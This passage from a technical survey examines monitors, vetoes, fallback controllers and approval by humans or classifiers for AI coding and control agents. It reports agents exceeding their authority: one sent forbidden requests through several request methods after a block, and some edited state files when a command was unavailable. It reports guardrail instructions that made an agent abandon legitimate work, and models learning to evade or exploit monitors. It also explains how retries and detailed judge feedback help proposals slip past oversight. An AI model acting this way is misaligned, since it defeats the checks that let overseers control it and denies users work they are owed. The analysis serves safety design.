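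A cap on retries makes it harder to get a bad proposal past the judge, either by luck or by learning from the judge's objections. It usually blocks little honest work. If a judge wrongly blocks 10% of good proposals, independently on each try, only one in 1,000 would fail three times. But the cap has to cover the whole task, because five iterations with three attempts each allow 15 tries. If the judge misses 17% of bad proposals, at least one of 15 independent tries would get through 94% of the time. PROCTOR starts each iteration with a fresh Optimizer that has no memory of earlier objections, which reduces learning across iterations but not the chance of passing by luck.

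Caps of this size are impractical in reinforcement learning. The coding runs by Wong and colleagues produced 256 answers at each of 400 steps, or about 102,000 answers. Even if a judge missed only one hack in 1,000, a model that hacked every time would have about 100 undetected hacks to learn from.

Designers can also reduce how much each verdict reveals. A bare rejection tells the proposer less than a numerical score, and a score tells it less than a written explanation. PROCTOR reports only the overall pass rate on its held-out cases, never which ones failed, and uses that rate as a warning rather than a target. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers on a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a model to exploit one flawed criterion. Wong and colleagues tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. With probes, this stopped the model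 from learning to disguise its internal activity, but the model could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. Dropping flagged answers didn't help with language-model judges.

Adjusting a model's weights directly to lower a monitor's score provides the most informative signal. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) replayed a fixed set of answers through models after training. The monitor still flagged nearly all the hacked answers when it had affected only the reward, but it flagged nothing when training had adjusted the weights directly against it.

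Withholding information also makes unintentional mistakes harder to correct. If an Optimizer exceeds a limit on examples, hiding the limit only wastes attempts. Fixed limits are usually safe to disclose because disclosure helps the proposer comply. Disclosing the details of a learned judge's objections is riskier, since they can help a proposer satisfy the judge without fixing the fault.

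## When blocking is itself harmful

When PROCTOR rejects a patch, the old prompt stays in use, and when the company's classifier stops an email, the email waits in the outbox. In either case, someone can try again later. The argument for the one-way rule assumes, as its fourth premise, that refusing an action does no damage. But in some systems, doing nothing is one of the most dangerous options.

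### Situations with no safe way to stop

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) points out, for example, that a model can cause a crash by refusing to steer a fast car that is approaching an obstacle.

A database migration, which changes how a database stores its records, can be almost as hard to interrupt. Suppose an agent has to lock a table of customer addresses against changes, copy the records into a new table, and then release the lock. If a monitor halts the agent during the copying, the lock stays on and customers cannot update their addresses.

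Some blocks of this kind are avoidable. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 16 infrastructure operations, including migrations, while another program changed the data after the agent read it but before the agent acted on it. Some changes made the action unsafe, as when a saved copy of the data failed validation just before the agent put it into use. Others, such as a new audit entry, didn't affect the action's safety.

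A guard that reacted to any change anywhere blocked the action in all 1,600 cases where the change was harmless. A guard that compared the record's version number blocked it in 80% of those cases, and one that rechecked whether the action's safety conditions still held blocked it in none. All three guards stopped every unsafe write in the main tests. However, the third guard depended on its list of conditions and missed all five extra hazards that the list did not cover.

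A delay during a conversation can also hurt someone. If a parent asks a chatbot whether the tablets their child just swallowed are dangerous, the question may trigger a classifier meant to prevent poisonings. A refusal that includes an emergency number does much less harm than one without, but the parent still loses time.

Alarms and shutdown commands resemble sabotage, so a monitor that has learned to stop destructive commands might well stop an agent from shutting down an overheating reactor. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for testing the advice that language models give to plant operators. It treats "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as actions that can be right or wrong, rather than as safe defaults. Engineers can specify when a delay becomes unsafe for each plant, and the tested model cannot shorten the period over which the evaluator checks for consequences.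 A model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling and still fail because its advice comes too late.

The subset test cannot detect any of this harm because it compares lists of permitted actions. However many actions a monitor removes, the agent can still choose to do nothing, which few base policies forbid.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. These rules are all safety properties, which have the form "nothing bad happens". A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. If P(τ) means that the run τ obeys the rule, then

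¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every continuation σ.

The lock in the migration illustrates the limit. "No program uses the locked table more than once" is a safety property, and the monitor enforces it by halting a program that is about to use the table again. "Every program that takes the lock eventually releases it" is not a safety property, because a program that still holds the lock might release it later, so the monitor can't detect a violation at any step. Halting the program would make matters worse, since it would then never release the lock.

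Adding a deadline does not help. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the lock" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment. But the monitor cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program, but everyone waiting for the lock would still be waiting.

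Schneider's result also includes a version of the one-way guarantee. Ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one. Schneider uses the extreme case, a monitor that rules out every run, to show that excessive strictness has drawbacks.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) examines what monitors could do if they had more power than just halting a program. Its monitors can also suppress an action, dropping it while the program continues, or insert an action the program did not request. Suppose every program takes the lock, uses the table at most twice and releases the lock. The company then lowers the limit to one use, and a program tries to use the table twice.

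| What the monitor can do | Actions that take effect | State of the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | take lock, use | still on |
| Halt or suppress | take lock, use, release | released by the program |
| Halt or insert | take lock, use, release | released by the monitor, which then halts the program |

Most of the vetoes described so far drop one action and let the agent continue, so they resemble suppression more than halting. Suppression works in this example because the program continues and releases the lock. If an agent gave up after a block, the lock would stay in place until something else released it.

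An edit automaton can both suppress and insert actions. It can hold back a series of actions until it has confirmed that they obey the rule, then carry them out together. Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any rule about individual finite runs this way, provided the delay does not change what the actions mean. Database transactions work similarly, in that either every step takes effect or none does. For the migration, this approach would be much better than a veto on each step.

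However, an agent often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a monitor has to pass each valid action before it considers another, and the program may attempt any actions in any order, then the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. They also warn that a monitor in a real-time system may not have time to compute its response. For example, a car can't hold back ten seconds of steering commands so that a monitor can approve them together.

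### Keeping a safe alternative available

Control engineers deal with this by preparing a safe action in advance. Crenshaw (2008) traces the approach, called the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha that combined a high-performance control system with a high-assurance one. The complex, high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time, and the simple, high-assurance one takes over when the complex one is about to put the machine in danger. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

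Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow program sorts correctly, but they cannot prove it for the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list without adding, deleting or altering items, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the work, so the system always sorts correctly.

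A controller's command is harder to check, because nobody may know whether it is the best one. Sha's solution is to ask whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe, x the current state and f(x, u) the state that follows command u. The system accepts u only if

f(x, u) ∈ R.

Otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the machine starts in R and the simple controller never takes it out of R, the machine stays in R however bad the complex controller is.

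Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop. The system makes a decision every half-second, during which the car covers 10 metres. At 40 metres from a wall, the system can let the complex controller continue, because the car will still have 30 metres left at the next decision. At 30 metres it has to brake, because after another half-second the car would have only 20. A monitor that checked only for a crash in the next half-second would not intervene at 20 metres, when a crash was already unavoidable.

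The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal controller is elaborate, but its secondary controller uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to learned controllers and stresses that the fallback need not match the main controller's abilities, as long as it keeps the system safe or returns it to safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

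According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the design anticipates. Few language-model agents have a fallback that meets these conditions. Braking is a well-understood way to make many cars safer, but an agent halfway through reorganising a company's accounts has no equivalent. For a migration, the nearest thing is a script that undoes the changes and releases the lock. The script must be written and tested before the agent starts.

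### Learning the monitor and the fallback together

Pandya and colleagues tried to train a fallback for cases where nobody has written one. Their guard, ReGuard, is a small language model that predicts whether an action will lead to failure and also supplies a replacement. Its training depends on a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the state s is from failure, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a situation z is

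V(z) = max over policies π of min over times t of ℓ(s_t).

The formula's value is how far the system stays from failure at its closest moment, if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means failure is already unavoidable. ReGuard learns to approximate this value from simulated outcomes. It allows the main model's action if the value after that action is positive, and otherwise substitutes the action it rates safest.

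In the first test, a model steered a simulated car around obstacles. It read a text description of the scene and could steer but not brake. When ReGuard did all the steering, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A guard with direct access to the true state of the simulation succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, recognising only 56% of the actions after which it would fail.

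In the next experiment, three small language models drove and the guards only intervened. One guard was a version of LlamaGuard retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Whenever it predicted one, the simulation stopped. This guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because a stopped simulation cannot crash, and the models reached the goal no more often with it than without a guard. ReGuard, which steered the car to safety instead, reached the goal most often with all three drivers. A benchmark that counted only failures would still have ranked the retrained LlamaGuard above ReGuard.

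Adding a fallback to LlamaGuard did not help much either, even one that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered from the start. LlamaGuard checked only one step ahead, so it often switched to the fallback when a crash was already unavoidable, like the monitor at 20 metres from the wall.

In the second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. One cart held seven items costing $469.89 in total. An unguarded model used its removals on cheap items and checked out at $118.98, while ReGuard got the total down to $40.94. A veto on removals would have left the total even higher. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the best unguarded small models. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training, and eight carts are too few to compare the models reliably.

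In the third test, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. When ReGuard gave advice only in dangerous situations, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who ignored advice that did not sound urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers had given ReGuard the correct steering command, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver rather than its ability to choose the command.

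These results support the idea that a guard that blocks an action also needs to plan a recovery. They fall far short of Sha's guarantee, since the car failed in almost a fifth of runs. The method also needs a simulator that detects harm reliably and a definition of failure that does not change after training. Both are easier to get for avoiding obstacles or staying within a budget than for office work.

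### Whether a fallback still only restricts

A guard that replaces the agent's action with a fallback does more than veto, because the agent never proposed the fallback. The system can still stay within the base policy if that policy already permits the fallback in that situation. A monitor that triggers a fixed, permitted fallback decides only when to take an action the system was already allowed to take. At worst, it never triggers the fallback or triggers it constantly, and designers can study both cases in advance.

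Suppose instead that the base policy lets a plant agent adjust pumps but requires an operator's approval for a shutdown. If a learned monitor can trigger an automatic shutdown by outputting "unsafe", it is in effect approving shutdowns in the operator's place. The company may have good reasons to give it that power, but it should then test the monitor as a component that can cause shutdowns, rather than rely on the argument that a bad veto can only be too strict.

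A learned fallback has even more freedom. In the driving test, ReGuard could choose only among steering commands, but as an adviser it could write any sentence. The base policy has to cover whatever the fallback produces, as it does when a weaker chat model answers in place of a stronger one.

Engineers disagree about whether the fallback must be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. A system with a learned fallback can therefore have a strict guarantee, but the guarantee comes from the checks around the fallback.

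In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, much as Cloudflare's ratchet removes permissions for the rest of a task. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the neural controller after a failure and can give control back to it. This makes the system more useful, but returning control loosens a restriction, just as restoring a permission does, so whatever decides on the return needs the same scrutiny as any other approver.

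### When a block sends the agent somewhere worse

A veto can do harm through the action the agent takes instead, as well as through the loss of the blocked action. In Ray's tests, for example, a few attacks succeeded only when a gate was on.

Suppose a company's agent can finish a task by a safe route or a risky one, and the base policy permits both. Without a filter, 5% of runs take the risky route and cause harm. The company adds a filter that wrongly blocks 10% of the safe runs, and each of those runs then switches to the risky route. Out of 100 runs, 9.5 switch and 5 would have taken the risky route anyway, so 14.5 now attempt it. If the filter misses 60% of those attempts, 8.7% of all runs cause harm, up from 5% without the filter.

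Let r be the share of runs that take the risky route without a filter, d the share of safe runs that the filter blocks and diverts, and m its miss rate. The filter reduces harm only if

m × [r + (1 − r)d] < r, or m < r / [r + (1 − r)d].

With these figures, the filter has to miss fewer than about 34% of risky runs. The calculation assumes that the filter catches diverted runs as often as other risky runs, that a run caught on the risky route stops for good, that every risky run that gets through does equal harm, and that abandoning work causes no loss. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 60% miss rate for the middle column.

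| Assumption | Runs that cause harm | Filter helps if it misses fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.7% | 34% |
| Only one in ten wrongly blocked runs switches to the risky route | 3.6% | 84% |
| Filter wrongly blocks 2% of safe runs instead of 10% | 4.1% | 72% |
| Runs caught on the risky route try it once more, with an independent verdict | 12.2% | 19% |
| Filter does not check diverted runs | 12.5% | no miss rate is low enough |

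The subset guarantee holds in every row because the base policy already permitted the risky route. A company that had forbidden that route would not have this problem.

The last row is plausible. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found that in one implementation of a guard called AttriGuard, a block could change whether the agent's next privileged action received the ordinary check. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which the agent may refuse the task or revise its action after a warning, and the guard also checks the revision.

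It is much less clear how often agents divert. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents behind a gate met a blocked path in 15 runs, and each time they stopped and reported the refusal. In a different kind of task, one agent sent seven forbidden requests using four request methods. *Permission Denied* (2026) found an average of 10.5 refusals in coding runs that hit a network block, compared with 1.4 in runs that hit a block on administrator privileges. Such persistence may be harmless, as when an agent retries a download, but it gives a fallible filter more chances to make a mistake.

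The largest comparison concerns guardrails given as written instructions rather than enforced by a hard veto. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that in 300 runs of a coding agent, these instructions prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 and introduced it in 7. The agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 runs, which never happened without the instructions. In these tasks, the guardrails helped more often than they harmed, and most of the harm was unfinished work.

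Two other tests support the same conclusion. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, the guard correctly blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent still completed what the user had authorised. The guard also wrongly blocked nine authorised actions, and all nine runs ended without the authorised result. *TACT-Bench* (2026) found that 91.7% of the runs blocked by one guard still ended in the correct, safe state. Another guard interrupted ten harmless runs, and all ten failed, though some of the actions it stopped may have been unauthorised.

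The samples are small, but they suggest that agents recover well from a correct block, which leaves the legitimate route open, and badly from a false block, which closes that route. An unfinished task may be only a nuisance in an office, but it is the main danger in the reactor or the half-finished migration.

### Forced blocks and urgent actions

An attacker who cannot get a harmful action past a guard may still try to make the guard block legitimate work, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) treats denial of service against agents' guardrails as a distinct threat. The one-way rule does not protect against this attack because it does not limit how much a component may refuse.

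A cap on retries, like PROCTOR's, keeps a blocked agent from trying forever. It is useful with guards such as the one in *OSGuard* (2026), where an agent operating a computer through its screen responds to each block by proposing a revised action from the same state. But the legitimate work still doesn't get done, and an attacker who can force blocks will quickly use up the retries. If the system instead allowed the action after the last retry, anyone persistent enough could get past the veto.

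It is usually better to bring in a person at that point. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the disputed action stays blocked after the last retry, and a person receives the full history and the guard's objections. The person can then release a harmless action without giving the guard any power to approve. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, make asking a person one of the guard's ordinary verdicts, alongside executing and refusing. They warn that routine interruptions get users into the habit of approving actions despite even the most serious alerts, so an attacker who forces many blocks may also make the reviewer less careful.

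Urgent actions need separate treatment because the reviewer may not answer in time. Suppose that failing to shut down an overheating reactor costs $10 million and an unnecessary shutdown costs $100,000. By the cost rule used earlier for safety margins, a monitor should block the command only if the shutdown is more than 99% likely to be unnecessary. Few learned monitors are reliable enough to judge this in emergencies, which are rare in their training data. It is simpler to exempt alarms, emergency stops and the release of locks from the learned monitor and leave them to fixed checks.

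People have to write that list in advance, and the agent should not be able to extend it just by reporting an emergency. In ADMITBench, a model's authority can narrow during an incident, but the model cannot widen it by claiming to need more. A temperature reading from an independent sensor is much harder to forge than a message claiming urgency. Even then, an attacker who controls the agent could order needless shutdowns without having to deceive the learned monitor. The exemption therefore makes most sense for actions that do little harm compared with the harm they prevent.

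## Human approval compared with approval by a second model

Under the one-way rule, whenever an agent needs an emergency exemption or anything else its base policy forbids, either a person must approve it or a fixed rule that a person wrote must allow it. How well the one-way rule works in practice therefore depends on how carefully people review requests, and the best evidence on that comes from programming agents.

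### How people answer permission prompts

In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts. Anthropic earlier reported 93%. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% of the proposed actions were bad, so neither rate proves that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they can be critical when they read closely. But people often reject a plan because they would have done the work differently, and that reason doesn't apply to a command that lists files.

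The steps users take to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. The 5% and 43% may be shares of all active users, in which case nearly every rule-writer had a rule this broad, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about half did.

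Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among OpenAI staff who use Codex, the company's programming agent. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off. These users presumably understood the risks better than most customers do.

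Rules that allow commands without asking the user change the base policy. A policy that requires the user to approve every command is strict, but adding a rule that allows Python makes it permit almost anything. Anthropic's software also saves many "don't ask again" approvals for future sessions in the same project.

Narrow rules are much safer, especially if the software interprets them cautiously. When a command has several parts, Claude Code runs it without a prompt only if every part is allowed, but a deny rule applies if any part matches. Setting an unfamiliar variable at the start of a command stops allow rules from matching it, but not deny rules. This caution doesn't help if an allow rule is too broad. For example, a rule that allows everything after "devbox run", which runs other programs in a project's environment, also allows a command that deletes the project.

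### Two systems that let a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode, whose two-stage classifier and error rates are described earlier, became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. By November, terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on, including those for Python, so users who had such rules get a stricter system than before. Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for anyone who had read every prompt carefully.

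The user can also restrict or permit actions in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to publish code until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent's assessment of the situation changes. To permit a blocked action, the user must name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history it would overwrite. This permission normally covers one action. The classifier rereads these statements from the conversation each time, so a restriction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

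OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent reviews the request in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same, but the reviewer is still a learned model that can approve actions outside those limits.

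Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, who was interrupted three times instead of 720.

OpenAI measured the reviewer's recall, which is the share of harmful cases it caught.

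| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| All prompt injections, including deletions and tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

OpenAI considers most of the extra misses in the third row too minor to matter. In the last row, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so some harmful steps might happen before the rejection.

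The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This figure measures convenience rather than accuracy, because a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee, and they don't expect systems of this kind ever to offer deterministic ones. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also wouldn't reliably stop a model that was hiding its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor.

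### What 1,053 testers missed

The most direct comparison of people with a model comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt's text was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but it never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands.

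Anthropic reports that the testers blocked 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Both blocked 137 of the same commands. Auto mode blocked another 800 that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A designer who follows the one-way rule would keep the person and add the classifier as a veto, so that a command runs only if both accept it. This would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Replacing the person with the classifier blocks 937, or 89.0%. Almost all the improvement over human approval therefore comes from the classifier's power to block, which it would also have as a veto. Letting the classifier approve commands as well means that six fewer are blocked, but people no longer have to answer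 prompts.

Those six blocks would take a lot of human effort. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to answer. At the study's rates, people would spend roughly 244 hours answering about 175,000 prompts for each dangerous command they caught that auto mode had missed. That might be worthwhile to save a hospital's records, but hardly to save a test file.

People also helped least where the classifier failed. They blocked 15% of the commands auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than 6.

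If people could overrule the classifier and answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands. A person who knows the classifier blocked a command may well review it more carefully, though the study did not test this. But Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts after repeated blocks, so an agent that keeps trying can eventually reach a reviewer who approves nearly everything.

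Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked faster. Fewer prompts might have kept the rate nearer to 17%, but testers would still have missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

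The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they had no code of their own to lose, though people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. The commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than agents' real mistakes, because they were clearly dangerous and had little to do with the user's request. Real mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards what the user asked for. The study also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

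Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without supervision. Its choice of commands could have favoured auto mode. But the gap is wide, and people would have blocked only 54% even if they had blocked four times as many commands. The study is good evidence that people who click through prompts miss obvious dangers. It is much weaker evidence about an expert reviewing a change to a live database, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

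In practice, a person and a classifier may also judge less independently than they did in the study. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed cases for which an AI system's prediction was wrong. They were right 63% of the time working alone and 53% of the time when they saw the prediction. A reviewer who knows that a classifier has already passed a command might likewise trust the classifier too much, and the number of extra blocks would then fall below even six.

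### Evidence from real sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions those systems flagged in each group, which makes this weaker evidence than the tester study.

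Two outside groups attacked auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks were withheld from Anthropic. Among these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

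Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks bypassed, on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves resisted nearly every attack and there were few left for the classifier to block.

In Codex, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. That is well below the 99.3% recall OpenAI reported for its own prompt-injection tests, but those tests used different attacks, and some attacks in this comparison may never have triggered a review. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

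### Why an independent test found 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode soon after its release and found that 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority went ahead. Anthropic had reported a rate of 17% for such actions.

The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine work on software systems, such as restarting services or cleaning up old files. Each request had a clear purpose but deliberately left out details such as which targets the agent could touch. The researchers then compared 253 actions with a hidden answer key. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so each action was objectionable enough for somebody to notice. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

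Part of the gap also arises because the classifier doesn't check every action. In the test, 36.8% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. This was most serious in the clean-up tasks, where 92.9% of the unauthorised actions went ahead. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

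By November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues had run the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's checker approved 54% of unauthorised actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. None of the three blocked unauthorised actions at a significantly different rate from authorised ones, so there was no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart.

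The main reason was missing information. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

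The researchers then added one statement to each request, setting out whose objects the agent could change and where. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

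Unlike a change of threshold, this reduced both kinds of error, because the checkers had more information. Stronger models didn't have the same effect. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Code's usual checker, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached its second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

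Some mistakes remained even with clear limits. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the checker can't identify the job's owner unless it reads the agent's earlier search results. In a common test across ten model settings, showing the checkers those results reduced the share of such commands they missed from 60% to 4%. But search results can also contain planted instructions, so Claude Code hides them from its classifier. Codex also sometimes identified an action as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway because the damage looked limited.

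People may be more useful for setting limits beforehand than for answering prompts. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs produced an unauthorised proposal, and the share of Claude Code's runs that reached the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%. However, Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so none were missing. A busy user would forget some, and the researchers did not test incomplete or mistaken limits.

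### Actions a model may never approve

Some designs let a model approve most actions, but not those in certain categories. Anthropic's classifier distinguishes hard denials, which nothing the user says can lift, from soft denials, which a written exception or a specific request such as "force-push this branch" can lift. The built-in hard denial covers sending private data outside. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

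Persuading the classifier that the user consented does not override a hard denial. The classifier can still fail to recognise the action as a leak, because the rule is written in ordinary prose and a model has to apply it. A company can also remove the built-in rule by accident if it writes its own list and leaves out the entry that keeps the defaults. Soft denials are weaker, since a developer's personal exception can override one that the company set. For actions that must never run, Anthropic advises companies to use deny rules, which ordinary code applies before the classifier sees the request.

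Claude Code also lets developers attach their own program, called a hook, which could contain another model. The hook can refuse an action outright. It can also approve an action that would prompt the user only by default, but according to Anthropic, its approval does not override explicit rules that deny an action or require a person's answer.

Under OpenAI's internal policy, there are fewer actions that the reviewer can't approve. OpenAI (2026) explains that Auto-review may approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Administrators set other limits that users can't override, including a list of forbidden websites. When a user overrules one of the reviewer's denials, the permission covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it, so the model can veto a person's attempt to loosen a restriction.

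### A judge for doubtful cases only

*CARE: Pre-Execution Command Verification for Shell-Executing LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, in which the model has authority only over cases that fixed rules cannot settle. This system is unrelated to the reward method of the same name. Fixed code first rewrites each command in a standard form to undo simple disguises, then scores it for what it does, which files it touches, whether it matches known attacks and how it is built.

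The system runs commands with low scores and blocks those with high scores. It also blocks a command with a score in between if there is strong evidence of danger, for example if the command reads a file of passwords. Only the remaining cases go to a language model, which is instructed to refuse when unsure.

The researchers tested 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. Only 23 commands went to the judge. With the fixed rules blocking everything in the middle band, CARE caught 167 dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 6 of the 329 safe ones, or 1.82%. With the judge, it caught the same 167 and wrongly blocked 3, or 0.91%. The three safe commands that were no longer blocked all copied files between computers. A change this small could easily be due to chance, though on a separate set of 300 harmless tasks the judge also reduced wrong blocks from 7 to 1.

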